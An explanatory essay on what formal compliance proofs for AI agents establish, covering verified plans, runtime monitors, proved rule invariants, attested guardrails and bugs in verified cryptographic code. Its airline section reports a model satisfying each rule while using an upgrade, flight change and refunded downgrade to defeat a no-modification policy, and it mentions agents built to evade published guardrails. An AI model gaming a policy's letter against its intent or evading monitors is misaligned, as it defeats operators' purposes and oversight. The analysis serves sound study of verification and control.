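# When an AI Agent Provably Follows a Flawed Policy: Effects on Scrutiny and Blame

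## What a compliance proof says and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling software tools, for example to look up a booking, issue a refund or edit a file. The organisation running the agent usually gives it a policy, a set of rules in ordinary language about what it may and may not do. Agents follow these rules unreliably. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two leading models of that year on customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% for following the rules and GPT-5 scored 83.7%.

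One remedy comes from formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification in every case the proof covers. A specification states precisely, usually in logic or code, what a system must do. For an agent, it is the formal version of the policy. Kamath and colleagues added software that tests each proposed action against a specification and makes the model try again if the action fails. With this software, both models scored 100%. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same score for four newer models on 207 tasks. Its system first tries to prove the agent's plan correct against the specification, then checks each tool call as it comes.

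Systems like these can supply a compliance proof, which is machine-checkable evidence that an agent's actions met its specification or that a stated check ran on them. There are several kinds of proof, and they differ greatly in what they cover. A compliance proof does not show that the agent did the right thing, though whoever has to accept one will be tempted to read it that way.

### Three claims in one sentence

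The statement "The agent followed its rules, so it did the right thing" combines three claims. The compliance claim is that the agent's actions met the specification. The translation claim is that the specification accurately expresses the written policy. The purpose claim is that the policy serves the intent of the people responsible for the system, meaning what they want the system to do and avoid, whether or not they wrote it down.

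A compliance proof establishes only that the agent complied with its specification. Under the definition Kamath and colleagues use, an agent complies when its trace, the running record of its tool calls with their inputs and outputs, satisfies the specification at every step. The definition does not include the policy document or anyone's intent. If a specification required every refund to go to a stranger's account, a proof that the agent complied would be just as valid.

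The translation claim can fail in small ways that are easy to overlook. He and colleagues had a language model draft formulas from the policy of a simulated airline, then checked them against the policy clause by clause. The work took a few hours and produced 24 formulas, but while auditing their results they still found that some formulas misstated the policy and others were missing. At least one oddity remains in the published list. The policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but either amount satisfies the printed formula in either case, so an agent that paid the cancellation rate for a delay would pass. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, records a Mistral model making that mistake in the same simulated airline.

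Automatic translation without careful human review looks worse, though the evidence is thin. According to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, an undated demonstration page for a policy-enforcement tool, a language model translated this airline's policy into logical rules ten times. Nine of the ten versions got the scope of a cancellation rule wrong. In those versions, if the agent had looked at a booking that the customer was free to cancel, it could cancel a different one.

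For the purpose claim there is a neat formal statement in Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*. They treat a policy as a function that takes the current state σ (booking records, the conversation so far) and a proposed action *a*, and returns "permit" or "deny". The documents that the agent receives induce one such function, π_spec. What the organisation really requires is another, π_req. The policy gap is the set of cases on which the two disagree:

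Gap = { (σ, *a*) : π_spec(σ, *a*) ≠ π_req(σ, *a*) }

Choi and colleagues give the example of a clause offering compensation to a customer who complains about a delay "and wants to change or cancel". An agent that takes this literally breaks no written rule when it turns away a customer who only complains, although the organisation, as Choi and colleagues reconstruct its wishes, meant to compensate anyone affected. If the written policy was translated faithfully into a formal specification, a compliance proof shows that the agent follows the rules, but it does not narrow the gap between the policy and what the organisation intended. Choi and colleagues make the same complaint about enforcement software generally, because it presupposes a complete and correct specification and so enforces a flawed one just as strictly. A specification is flawed in this sense if an agent can meet it in full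 while defeating its intent, because a rule is wrong, missing or too weak.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking whether the system meets the specification, and "validation" to mean checking whether the specification expresses the intent.

The difference between verification and validation matters because only verification can end in a proof. Verification checks a trace or program against a set of formulas, and since both are formal objects, a machine can settle whether the formulas are satisfied. Validation checks a formal object against what a group of people want. Their wishes are partly unwritten and perhaps inconsistent, so a proof checker can't process them, and people have to do the validation by reading, testing and arguing.

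Writing the organisation's intent down in logic and verifying against that often helps. But the formula is then a second specification, and somebody still has to ask whether it expresses what the organisation wants.

He and colleagues use "verify" roughly to mean checking plans against specifications, and "validate" to mean checking specifications against the policy. Their validation therefore addresses the translation claim. They did not set out to judge whether the airline's rules were sensible.

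### Changing a ticket that cannot be changed

A case from late 2025 shows this at a small scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety and capability report published with the model, describes how the model acted as a customer service agent in τ²-bench, a test suite from Sierra. The customers are simulated, the airline is fictional, and the agent works with a booking database and a written policy. Under the policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Bookings in higher cabins can change flights as long as the origin, destination and trip type stay the same.

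When customers with basic economy tickets asked to change their flights, Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded them to a higher cabin and then changed the flights, rather than refusing. The policy allows upgrades, and it allows flight changes for higher cabins. The model wrote in its reasoning, "This would be within policy!"

Nobody attached a compliance proof to these runs, but the rule is short enough to write out and check by hand. For every call *a* that updates a booking, require:

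cabin_before(*a*) ≠ basic economy ∨ flights_after(*a*) = flights_before(*a*)

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the formula is true if, at the moment of the call, either the booking is not in basic economy or the call does not change the flights. A trace complies if every call in it satisfies the formula.

Cao's 2026 audit of the same policy includes a trace with real entries. A simulated customer, Ivan Rossi, has a basic economy booking for three passengers from Newark through Miami to Los Angeles and wants a nonstop flight on the same day. The sequence takes two calls.

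| Call | Cabin before → after | Flights before → after | Why the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | basic economy → economy | HAT202, HAT232 → HAT202, HAT232 | flights unchanged |
| Change flights | economy → economy | HAT202, HAT232 → HAT041 | cabin is not basic economy |

Each call complies with the policy, so a proof checker would have to accept the whole trace, even though a customer who bought a ticket that "cannot be modified" is now on a different flight.

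The trick works because the specification constrains each call separately. Suppose the airline meant that anyone who buys basic economy must keep the flights they bought. Enforcing that would require comparing the booking at purchase with the booking at the end, which the formula never does. If the formula used the cabin at purchase instead of cabin_before(*a*), the upgrade would still pass, but the flight change would fail. That still wouldn't block a second manoeuvre described in the system card, in which the model cancelled the booking and made a new one on the desired dates, because the new booking would have its own cabin at purchase.

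It is debatable how badly the two calls defeat the airline's purpose, since the policy makes the customer pay the difference for the upgrade, and the airline may be content to sell flexibility to anyone who pays for economy. But Anthropic mentions an optional third call that downgrades the cabin again. This call doesn't change the flights, so it also satisfies the formula, and another clause of the policy entitles the customer to a refund when the new cabin is cheaper. The customer ends up in basic economy on new flights, with most of the upgrade cost refunded. It is hard to think of a purpose for the original rule that this outcome wouldn't defeat, yet the compliance proof for the three-call trace would be as valid as the one for two calls.

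The formula above is a simplification, but the one that He and colleagues publish for this clause behaves similarly. It requires the agent to have looked up the booking first, and then:

cabin ≠ basic economy ∨ new_cabin ≠ cabin

Both calls in Rossi's trace satisfy the formula, provided that the lookups took place. So would a single call that changed the cabin and the flights together, because the new cabin differs from the old one. The plain-English gloss on the formula allows "cabin changes only", so the translation claim also fails for the formula as printed. This also happens in practice, as each of the three models Cao tested tried the combined call once. A compliance proof would therefore miss two separate faults in this example. The formula does not match the policy, which a careful reader of both could notice. The policy also does not match what the airline wanted, and comparing the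 formula with the policy would never reveal that.

### Agent or policy?

The benchmark's grader scored the upgrade-then-change sequence as a failure because its rubric required the agent to refuse. Anthropic's documents describe the episode differently. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch announcement, calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and attributes the failing score to the benchmark not accounting for it. But it also says that in other contexts a clever path around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in ways its makers did not intend. The system card does not use the word "legitimate" in its account of the episode. It describes the result as an outcome that the policy existed to prevent, and refers to a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions.

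The system card also reports a test in which the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated explicitly that its aim was to prevent any path to modification, not just direct modification. The card gives no figures. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model had no settled disposition to get round the airline and would respect the intent once someone stated it, which is a reason to blame the policy. But a good human employee often grasps what a rule is for without an extra sentence, and an agent that needs one every time is risky to deploy. The difficulty even appears in the model's reasoning, as printed in the announcement ("he wants to change the flights, not just the cabin"), before the model looks for a way past it.

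In his post *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) firmly sided with the agent. He wrote that human staff had done the same for him, and he considered it aligned behaviour unless the agent had been explicitly told to follow the spirit of the rules. His advice to an airline that disliked the result was "Fix the rule." He also asked other models, and Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 all sided with the airline.

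The grader cannot settle the question, because the benchmark's answer keys conflict. Cao found that the key for Rossi's task requires the upgrade followed by the flight change, while the key for another task, under the same clause, requires the agent to refuse. A later release of the benchmark removed the conflict without changing the policy text, by having one simulated customer ask for the upgrade and the other reject it. The benchmark also gave full marks to a run, described by He and colleagues, in which an agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. They call this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit.

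Researchers who use these tasks have had to decide what counts as correct. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for an earlier version of the airline test keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, partly because some answer keys contradict the policy. When the two conflict, Choi and colleagues instead treat the answer key as the airline's real requirement and the policy as the error. The proposed repairs to the policy also assume different things about what the airline wants. The clearer wording that Anthropic tested blocks every route, while the sentence that Cao suggests would stop the agent from proposing an upgrade for this purpose but let it go ahead if the customer asked.

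We can't tell whether the agent or the policy was at fault, because nobody can say what the basic economy rule was for. The airline is fictional and has no policy owner, meaning no named person or body that answers for whether the policy is right. A real airline could in principle explain the rule's purpose, though its managers might disagree about it.

### Less scrutiny, and a shift of blame

If the airline were real and every changed booking came with a compliance proof, reviewers might stop examining the policy. Once the losses came to light, blame might also shift away from the people who wrote the policy.

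The worry about scrutiny rests on automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and to discount, or fail to seek, evidence against it. This bias can lead people to act on an automated aid's wrong advice (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). Suppose software built on the compensation formula above recommends $100 per passenger. A clerk makes a commission error by approving the payment when a record on the screen shows that the flight was only late. A reviewer makes an omission error by opening Rossi's file, seeing no warning on either call, and not noticing that a basic economy passenger has changed flights.

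Compliance proofs don't quite fit this picture, because what a valid proof establishes is true. The mistake occurs when the reader infers the purpose claim from the compliance claim, a step the proof itself doesn't support. Omission therefore looks like the more natural danger, and findings about people who trust faulty aids may not fully apply to people who trust a correct but narrow one.

Blame, responsibility and legal liability can fall on different parties. Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault and deserves censure. Responsibility, as used here, concerns whose job it was to get something right and who must answer for it, and an organisation can assign it before anything happens. Legal liability is an obligation that the law imposes, usually to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and some kinds require no fault. For example, customers might blame the chatbot, the airline's fares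 department might have been responsible for the clause, and a court might order the company to pay.

Less scrutiny and shifted blame could each occur without the other. A fares department might stop rereading its policy once the proofs start to arrive. When the losses surface, the newspapers and the board could still blame the department at least as harshly as they would have without the proofs. At another company, reviewers might read the policy, find the upgrade route and report it, and management might decide to accept it. When the company later produces its proofs, the public could conclude that the system worked as designed and no one did anything wrong, so the people who wrote the policy would escape blame even though reviewers had found the flaw.

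The direction of the second effect is also not obvious. A sound proof rules out one explanation of the harm, that the agent disobeyed its specification. The remaining possible causes are the translation, the policy, and the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof's conclusion to hold, such as the proof checker and the input data. Logically, a compliance proof should therefore turn investigators' attention to the people who wrote and approved the rules, but whether people reason that way is an empirical question.

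## Establishing what a given proof covers

A compliance proof rules out only the disobedience it covers, and a label such as "formally verified" does not show how much the proof covers. The label can refer to a theorem about an agent's plan, about a set of rules, or about the program that checks the rules. Some of the evidence now offered contains no theorem, only a signature confirming that a particular program ran. Anyone who has to accept a compliance proof can find its limits by asking five questions.

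1. What exact property does the proof establish?
2. Which actions does it range over, and what happens when the check can't reach a verdict?
3. What is in the trusted base?
4. What does the proof assume about its inputs, such as database records, file labels or a customer's statements?
5. Who wrote the specification, what did they write it from, and who compared the two?

To answer the first question, read the formula itself, because an English gloss can promise more than the formula delivers, as it did for the basic economy rule. He and colleagues gloss one of their example formulas as "Refund must derive from reservation". It requires that for every refund call *c* there is a booking lookup *c′* with:

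*c′*.result ⇝ *c*.amount ∧ *c′*.booking = *c*.booking

The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means that the value on its right depends on the value on its left. So the agent must have looked up the same booking, and the refund must depend on what it found there. An agent that looked up the fare, multiplied it by ten and refunded the result would satisfy the formula. The property is still useful because it stops an agent from inventing a refund, but it doesn't ensure that the amount is correct.

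### A verified plan with runtime enforcement

Of the two stages in Soteria, the system from He and colleagues, only the first involves a theorem.

Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan is a graph of stages joined by tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to take. A plan for a cancellation might look up the booking, check that the customer has not flown any of it, work out how long ago the customer booked, and either cancel or decline. Dafny, an automated program verifier, tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's stated preconditions, that the plan never gets stuck, and that every path through it satisfies all the formulas in the specification. If the plan skips the check for flown segments, the proof fails, and the model gets a diagnosis and can retry up to eight times. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks,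 65 of 68 plans passed within that limit. If no plan passes, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one.

Runtime enforcement begins when the agent starts acting. In the default mode, the agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each proposed tool call, together with all earlier calls, against the same formulas and blocks any call that would violate one. At the end of the task, the monitor also checks for obligations the agent has not met, such as reading a file back after writing it.

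Most of the reported gain in compliance comes from the monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini and an unverified plan, 74% of airline tasks finished without a violation. Proving the plans raised this to 80%, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. For Gemini 3 Flash, proving the plans raised the figure only from 54% to 56%, and the monitor again raised it to 100%. The monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues use to count violations, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the monitor works. A buyer should therefore ask for evidence about the monitor and its log as well as the Dafny proof.

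The formulas range over tool calls, and the clause-by-clause check of the policy was limited to rules about database changes that a monitor could enforce from the record of calls. Neither covers what the agent tells the customer, so an agent could misquote a fare and still comply with the formulas. The cancellation formula, like the compensation formula, looks too loose. It allows any insured booking to be cancelled, although an example plan in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or weather.

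The proof of a plan assumes that each tool behaves as its description states. If the tool that checks for flown segments gives wrong answers, a verified plan will cancel bookings it shouldn't. The monitor aborts the run when a tool's result contradicts the description, but it can't detect a plausible wrong answer. Dafny and the software that records the calls are also part of the trusted base.

Task success mostly rose too. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of airline tasks completed without a violation rose from 52% to 88%, and the cost per task rose from $0.32 to $0.80. On a set of file and terminal tasks, the share rose from 11.6% to 18.6% and the cost more than halved. But the agent completed 30.2% of those tasks without Soteria if violations are ignored, so it completed some of them only by breaking a rule. These figures come from single runs. When He and colleagues repeated the airline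 test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller retry budget, Soteria averaged 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec, a runtime monitor without verified plans. The confidence intervals overlap, so Soteria's advantage in task success over a plain monitor may be small in that setting. Soteria had no violations in any of the five runs, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4.

### Rules with proved invariants

Soteria can rely on named tools with labelled inputs. But an agent working in a computer's terminal can run any program, and the text of a command may not show which files the program will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command first and judging it afterwards.

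Their system, also called Tether, runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network traffic. It records the program's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying and uploading. A monitor written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, tests these actions against the rules. If the rules allow all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

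The monitor also keeps a security label on every file. Suppose a company labels its server inventory Sensitive. The agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, which passes the label on to the report. When the agent runs the same upload command again, the monitor blocks it. The label follows the data through any number of copies, so the agent can't get around the rule by first copying the data to temporary files.

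Sistla and colleagues use "policy" for a set of 24 formal rules, which is really a specification. Lean checked a proof that these rules preserve seven invariants, statements that stay true throughout a run. One is that data labelled Secret reaches only local hosts. Another is that an agent that has seen sensitive or untrusted data can't raise its own privileges. The theorem holds for every sequence of allowed actions, of any length and from any starting state. It is much broader than a proof about one plan, and it concerns the quality of the rules as well as obedience to them.

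But the theorem is about abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether translates real commands into them correctly. The translation must therefore be trusted, along with the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the file-system layer, the network proxy and Lean itself. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating random chains of file operations and comparing Tether's reading of them with the known answer. They also had a hostile agent attack it. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed gaps, including missing support for hard links, which give one file a second name. A gap like this can let data leak while all seven theorems remain true, because a copy that the translation misses is not in the sequence of actions that the theorem describes.

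The inputs need as much attention. The guarantee for Secret data applies only if someone has labelled the data Secret, and an unlabelled file counts as Public by default. Another invariant is that no data reaches a blocklisted host, but the blocklist in the published rules is empty by default, so this invariant holds trivially until someone adds a host.

To measure safety, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks in scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. When the team gave Auto Mode Tether's rules to read, its false-alarm rate fell to 3.5%, lower than Tether's, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks. Because the runs were recordings, the team has no figure for task success. It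 also gives no figure for overall overhead, though it reports that the tracing slowed its experiments.

The runs scored as in scope exclude those that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block outright but can't yet follow in detail. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as planting malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of trajectories on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a monitor that understands content. A company whose agents mostly write code should expect many of the dangerous actions to fall in that group.

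A language model drafted the 24 rules from a list of safety goals. The team then tried each draft on benchmark traces, rechecked the invariants and revised the rules until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. The low false-alarm rate was therefore measured partly on traces used to revise the rules, and an organisation whose work differs from the benchmark may see more false alarms.

### Checkers that come with a proof

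In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) have a language model do the work of turning a policy document into code. The model writes a specification in Lean, a checker for each rule, and a proof that the checker accepts exactly what the specification accepts. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. A person then only has to compare the specification with the policy, without reading the checker's code.

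One rule in a simulated shop's policy requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original payment method. When the agent proposes a cancellation, software takes the refund target from the tool call and looks for the payment source earlier in the record. The rule's checker then compares the two. If they differ, the system blocks the call and explains why. If the payment source is missing, the checker returns "unknown" and the agent continues.

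The theorem here covers the checker, not any particular run of the agent. It doesn't prove that the checker received the right values, or any values at all. Bhat and colleagues measured this and found very few errors. Their software made none in 14,587 tool calls, and a small language model made none in extracting 398 values from users' messages. But some of those values, such as whether a customer is travelling, are only what the customer said. The model can copy a false statement accurately, and the proved checker will then approve an action based on it.

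The proof reduces review work, but it didn't produce the large improvement in scores. On 114 simulated telephone-support tasks, Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized model, scored 32.17% by itself and 83.77% with the Lean checkers, using 112% as many tokens (the chunks of text the model generates). With Python checkers that people had validated by hand but nobody had proved, it scored 87.70% and used 97% as many tokens.

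Most of the gain came from rules that the team added after studying a few runs, and from a check that a small model derived from each customer's request. Python checkers built from the policy alone reached only 42.11%. In one case the benchmark required the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data, while the policy allowed "at most 2GB", so a checker proven correct against that policy would have accepted 1 GB.

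Bhat and colleagues report no Lean version for a separate test of agent safety. In that test, checkers built from a list of known failure modes raised the safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%. Adding checks drawn from each request raised it to 72.31%, using about 32% more tokens than the unassisted model. The checkers sometimes blocked harmless actions because the listed failure modes were vague.

### Attestation that a guardrail ran

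An outsider dealing with someone else's agent has a more basic worry about whether the operator switched the safeguards on at all. Hardware attestation can settle that by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer that protects the code inside it even from the machine's owner. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that such an environment can also give a remote party cryptographic evidence that an agent is running specific, unmodified code.

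*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to guardrails, programs that screen an agent's inputs and outputs.

1. The operator publishes the code of the guardrail and of a wrapper program around it, and loads both into the sealed area.
2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of this code, which would change if anyone altered a line.
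3. The operator loads the agent itself, which stays private.
4. When the agent answers an input *x* with a response *r*, the hardware signs a document containing the fingerprint and a second one, Hash(*x*, *r*), computed from the input and the response.
5. The user recomputes both fingerprints and checks the signature against the cloud provider's key.

In simulated attacks, this check caught every altered guardrail, every altered document and every altered response.

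Each attestation covers one response, so a valid attestation for one answer is no evidence about the next. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users ask the agent for the attestation document when they want it. Jin and colleagues also permit a version that fingerprints only the response, which does not show what question the agent was answering.

The specification is whatever the guardrail's code does, and the guardrail may work poorly. Jin and colleagues tested several guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. The attestation would have been equally valid for the unsafe examples the guardrail missed. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail and build an agent that evades it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising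 the attestation as proof of safety.

The trusted base includes Amazon's cloud software, which measures the code and protects the signing key, and the wrapper program, which must prevent the agent from bypassing the guardrail. It also includes an outside service, because in the experiments the attested code called Llama Guard through that service instead of running it inside the sealed area. The user therefore has to decide separately whether to trust the verdicts it returns.

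Responses took about 34% longer on average. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server that would otherwise be enough, mainly because the sealed area needs more memory. Jin and colleagues measured no effect on task success.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a statement without seeing the private data behind it, offer outsiders another kind of evidence. *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI*, an undated statement from o1Labs, a company developing this technology, gives the example of a fund whose trading agent must respect an investor's limits. The investor wants evidence that it did, but the fund does not want to reveal its positions. A cryptographic receipt could show that an enforcement point checked each trade against the approved limits. However, o1Labs cautions, "You are not proving that the agent followed policy." The receipt shows only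 that the enforcement point did its job on the trades that passed through it. o1Labs publishes no measurements, and it recommends the technique where a distrustful outsider, sensitive data and delegation between agents are all present, considering it overkill otherwise.

### Failures that raise no error

Despite these qualifications, *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) gives a good reason to think the evidence is worth having. The study ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap and now old model, on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, where many tools carry out any well-formed request whether or not the policy permits it. Of the failures, 78% were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong and no tool had raised an error. The agent may even report success. To find such a failure, a reviewer has to use the policy and the customer's request to work out what the database should contain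 in each case.

Reddy and colleagues then added four "gates", short programs that check the database before the agent changes it and reject changes that break a rule. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and a repetition with 750 runs gave almost the same gain. The estimated chance that the agent would complete a task correctly in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In one task, the simulated customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checked the booking record rather than the customer's story. Agents with gates handled all 16 runs correctly, while no setup without gates handled more than one.

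Nobody proved these gates correct, but they act at the same point as Soteria's monitor, so they give an idea of what enforcement can remove. A reviewer who has good evidence that a sound check covers a rule has little reason to search the logs for breaches of it. This saves the reviewer work, especially for rules like the one on cancellations, where looking for breaches means comparing each booking's fare, date, insurance and flight history.

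The gates eliminated a net 31 of the 176 failures in the main experiment, or about 18%. An agent can still misunderstand the customer and record the wrong flight without breaking any rule, and an agent whose request is refused may not find a permitted way to finish. The evidence that the gates help comes from one domain, and they brought no benefit in a simulated shop whose tools already refuse forbidden requests. A newer model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once and treat the result as suggestive.

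Their audit of individual gates shows that a proof that a check ran does not establish that its decisions were correct. The cancellation gate rejected 161 requests, all correctly. The baggage gate rejected 42, including 40 changes that the correct solution required. An attestation that the baggage gate had run on every request would still have been valid.

The table sets each kind of evidence against the three claims in "The agent followed its rules, so it did the right thing".

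| Kind of evidence | Compliance claim | Translation claim | Purpose claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified plan with runtime enforcement (Soteria) | Covers tool calls, provided that the tools behave as described | Not proved; people compared the formulas with the policy | Not covered |
| Rules with proved invariants (Tether) | Covers commands whose effects the system traces and translates correctly | The rules are formal from the start, but people must label files and list hosts correctly | Covered in part: the rules preserve seven stated invariants, and people must judge whether those are the right ones |
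| Checkers that come with a proof (interwhen) | Covers actions for which the software supplied the right values | The checker provably matches the specification; a person must compare the specification with the policy | Not covered |
| Hardware attestation (Proof-of-Guardrail) | Covers only that the published guardrail code ran for one response | Not covered | Not covered |
| Zero-knowledge receipt | Covers only the actions that passed through the enforcement point | Not proved; a person must approve the formal rules | Not covered |

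## Recognising a verified system that meets the wrong specification

Engineers were proving software correct long before anyone proved things about AI agents, and some of the software they proved has still gone wrong. A tiny example is leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a chosen length. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses a collection of formally verified versions, most of which have bugs according to one critic. The Lean version, given a Hebrew letter with several accent marks, prints three dashes too few because it counts each mark as a character. The proofs establish that

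length(leftpad(*c*, *n*, *s*)) = max(*n*, length(*s*))

where *c* is the padding character, *n* the chosen length and *s* the text. The equation holds for whatever the computer means by "length". Users wanted the text to line up on the screen. Nobody had proved that, and it would be hard even to state, since it depends on the font.

Computer Things sorts such failures into invalid proofs, wrong properties and wrong assumptions, but describes the boundaries as fuzzy. For example, programmers once argued that binary search was correct for integers of any size, then ran it on machines whose integers overflow. That error could count as a wrong property or a wrong assumption. A finer division is more useful for judging an agent's compliance proof, because the faults are detected in different ways.

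| Fault | What goes wrong | How it could look in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | The specification states something other than the intent | The formula swaps the compensation for delays and cancellations |
| Missing constraint | The specification covers the right subject but leaves some value free | The basic economy formula never compares the final flights with those the customer bought |
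| Missing property | Nobody wrote a formula for some part of the behaviour | No formula covers what the agent tells the customer |
| False assumption | The proof holds only under conditions that the real world doesn't meet | The tool that checks for flown segments gives wrong answers |
| Faulty trusted base | Something beneath the proof misbehaves | The monitor misreads a command, as early versions of Tether did with hard links |
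| Invalid or unchecked proof | No sound proof exists, whatever the label suggests | Soteria goes ahead with a partly verified plan, and a reader takes the plan for a proved one |

Only the top three rows describe a flawed specification. The problems in the other rows can cause failures even when the specification is good, so finding one is no reason to rewrite the policy.

### The wrong constant in libcrux

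Libcrux is a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Among other things, it implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Cryspen writes many of its proofs in F*, a programming language and proof system. Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* how they used F* to prove the code "panic free and functionally correct", meaning that it doesn't crash and computes what it should.

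ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328 and saves space by squeezing them into *d* bits. Decompression scales a squeezed number *x* back up. With *q* = 3329, the standard defines it as

Decompress(*x*) = ⌊(*q*·*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and adding half the divisor beforehand turns that into ordinary rounding to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's F* specification added 1664 instead of 2^(*d*−1). For *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the two formulas give:

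- specification: ⌊(3329 + 1664) / 16⌋ = ⌊312.06⌋ = 312
- standard: ⌊(3329 + 8) / 16⌋ = ⌊208.56⌋ = 208

The number 1664 is correct in the compression function just above, which divides by 3329, so somebody probably copied it from there. The error is even plainer for zero, which should decompress to zero, but the specification gives 104 when *d* = 4.

The rival firm Symbolic Software found the error by reading the file. Its post *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) dates the error to August 2024, when the file first appeared, so it had been public for 18 months. The post overstates slightly when it says the formula disagrees with the standard on every input. For *d* = 11, both give 0 when *x* = 0 and 2 when *x* = 1. But the error is real, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the arithmetic, whatever they think of a competitor's motives.

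The code was never proved to match the wrong formula. The shipped code, written in Rust, used the correct one, and Cryspen's build system accepted the step linking code to specification without checking it. Symbolic Software argues that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. That seems wrong, because code that returns 208 can't satisfy a specification that requires 312. Anyone who tried to finish the proof would have failed and probably found the mistake. The danger was instead that an engineer who trusted the specification would change the correct code to match it.

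The same post reports two more errors that a completed check should have exposed. The encryption specification left out a conversion step and so added quantities in two different representations. A lemma, or intermediate theorem, stated that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit. Cryspen's status page listed the lemma's module as fully verified, but the file's header marked it as only loosely checked, and the default build skipped the proof. The false lemma belongs in the bottom row of the table.

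Running the proofs might not have exposed a fourth error. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) reports a definition that should multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*, but multiplies *x* by itself. A setting hides the definition from the prover, which relies instead on separate, unproved statements that describe multiplication correctly. The shipped code uses the processor's own multiplication and is unaffected. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof resting on this file is unsound. The definition and the statements contradict each other, and a prover can in principle derive anything from a contradiction, but the firm gives no example of wrong code that passed verification.

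The firm also reported a fault in unverified code, which shows why evidence that a check ran doesn't establish that the check works. A program that checks digital signatures should reject any signature whose largest component reaches a certain bound. For one setting, the bound should have been 130,994, but the code used 262,066. The format can't hold a component above 131,072, so the check ran on every signature but could never reject one.

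Bhargavan (2026) gave Cryspen's side of the dispute in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, published on 12 February, the same day as the finding about the constant. Bhargavan was replying to earlier criticism about errors in code outside the proofs, chiefly Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code," Bhargavan wrote, adding that verified libraries still need manual review and testing and that Cryspen had begun to make its documentation more precise. Cryspen does not seem to have replied publicly to the findings about the specification, but it fixed the signature check and another fault reported with it. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of a Cryspen security advisory, credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with first reporting two further problems.

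The two sides disagree partly about what counts as verified code. Where the specification had the wrong constant, the program that people run was correct, so Bhargavan's statement may be true of that program. Symbolic Software also counts specifications and proofs as verified code. The two sides hardly differ on where most bugs lie. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 flaws in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

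The closest case to a valid proof against a wrong specification comes from Bhargavan's own account of HACL*, an older verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. In nine years of use, the team twice found errors in the specifications it was verifying against and had to change both the code and the proofs. Bhargavan doesn't describe the errors or how the team found them. More often, users found bugs in the small unverified parts when they ran the code on platforms the project hadn't tested.

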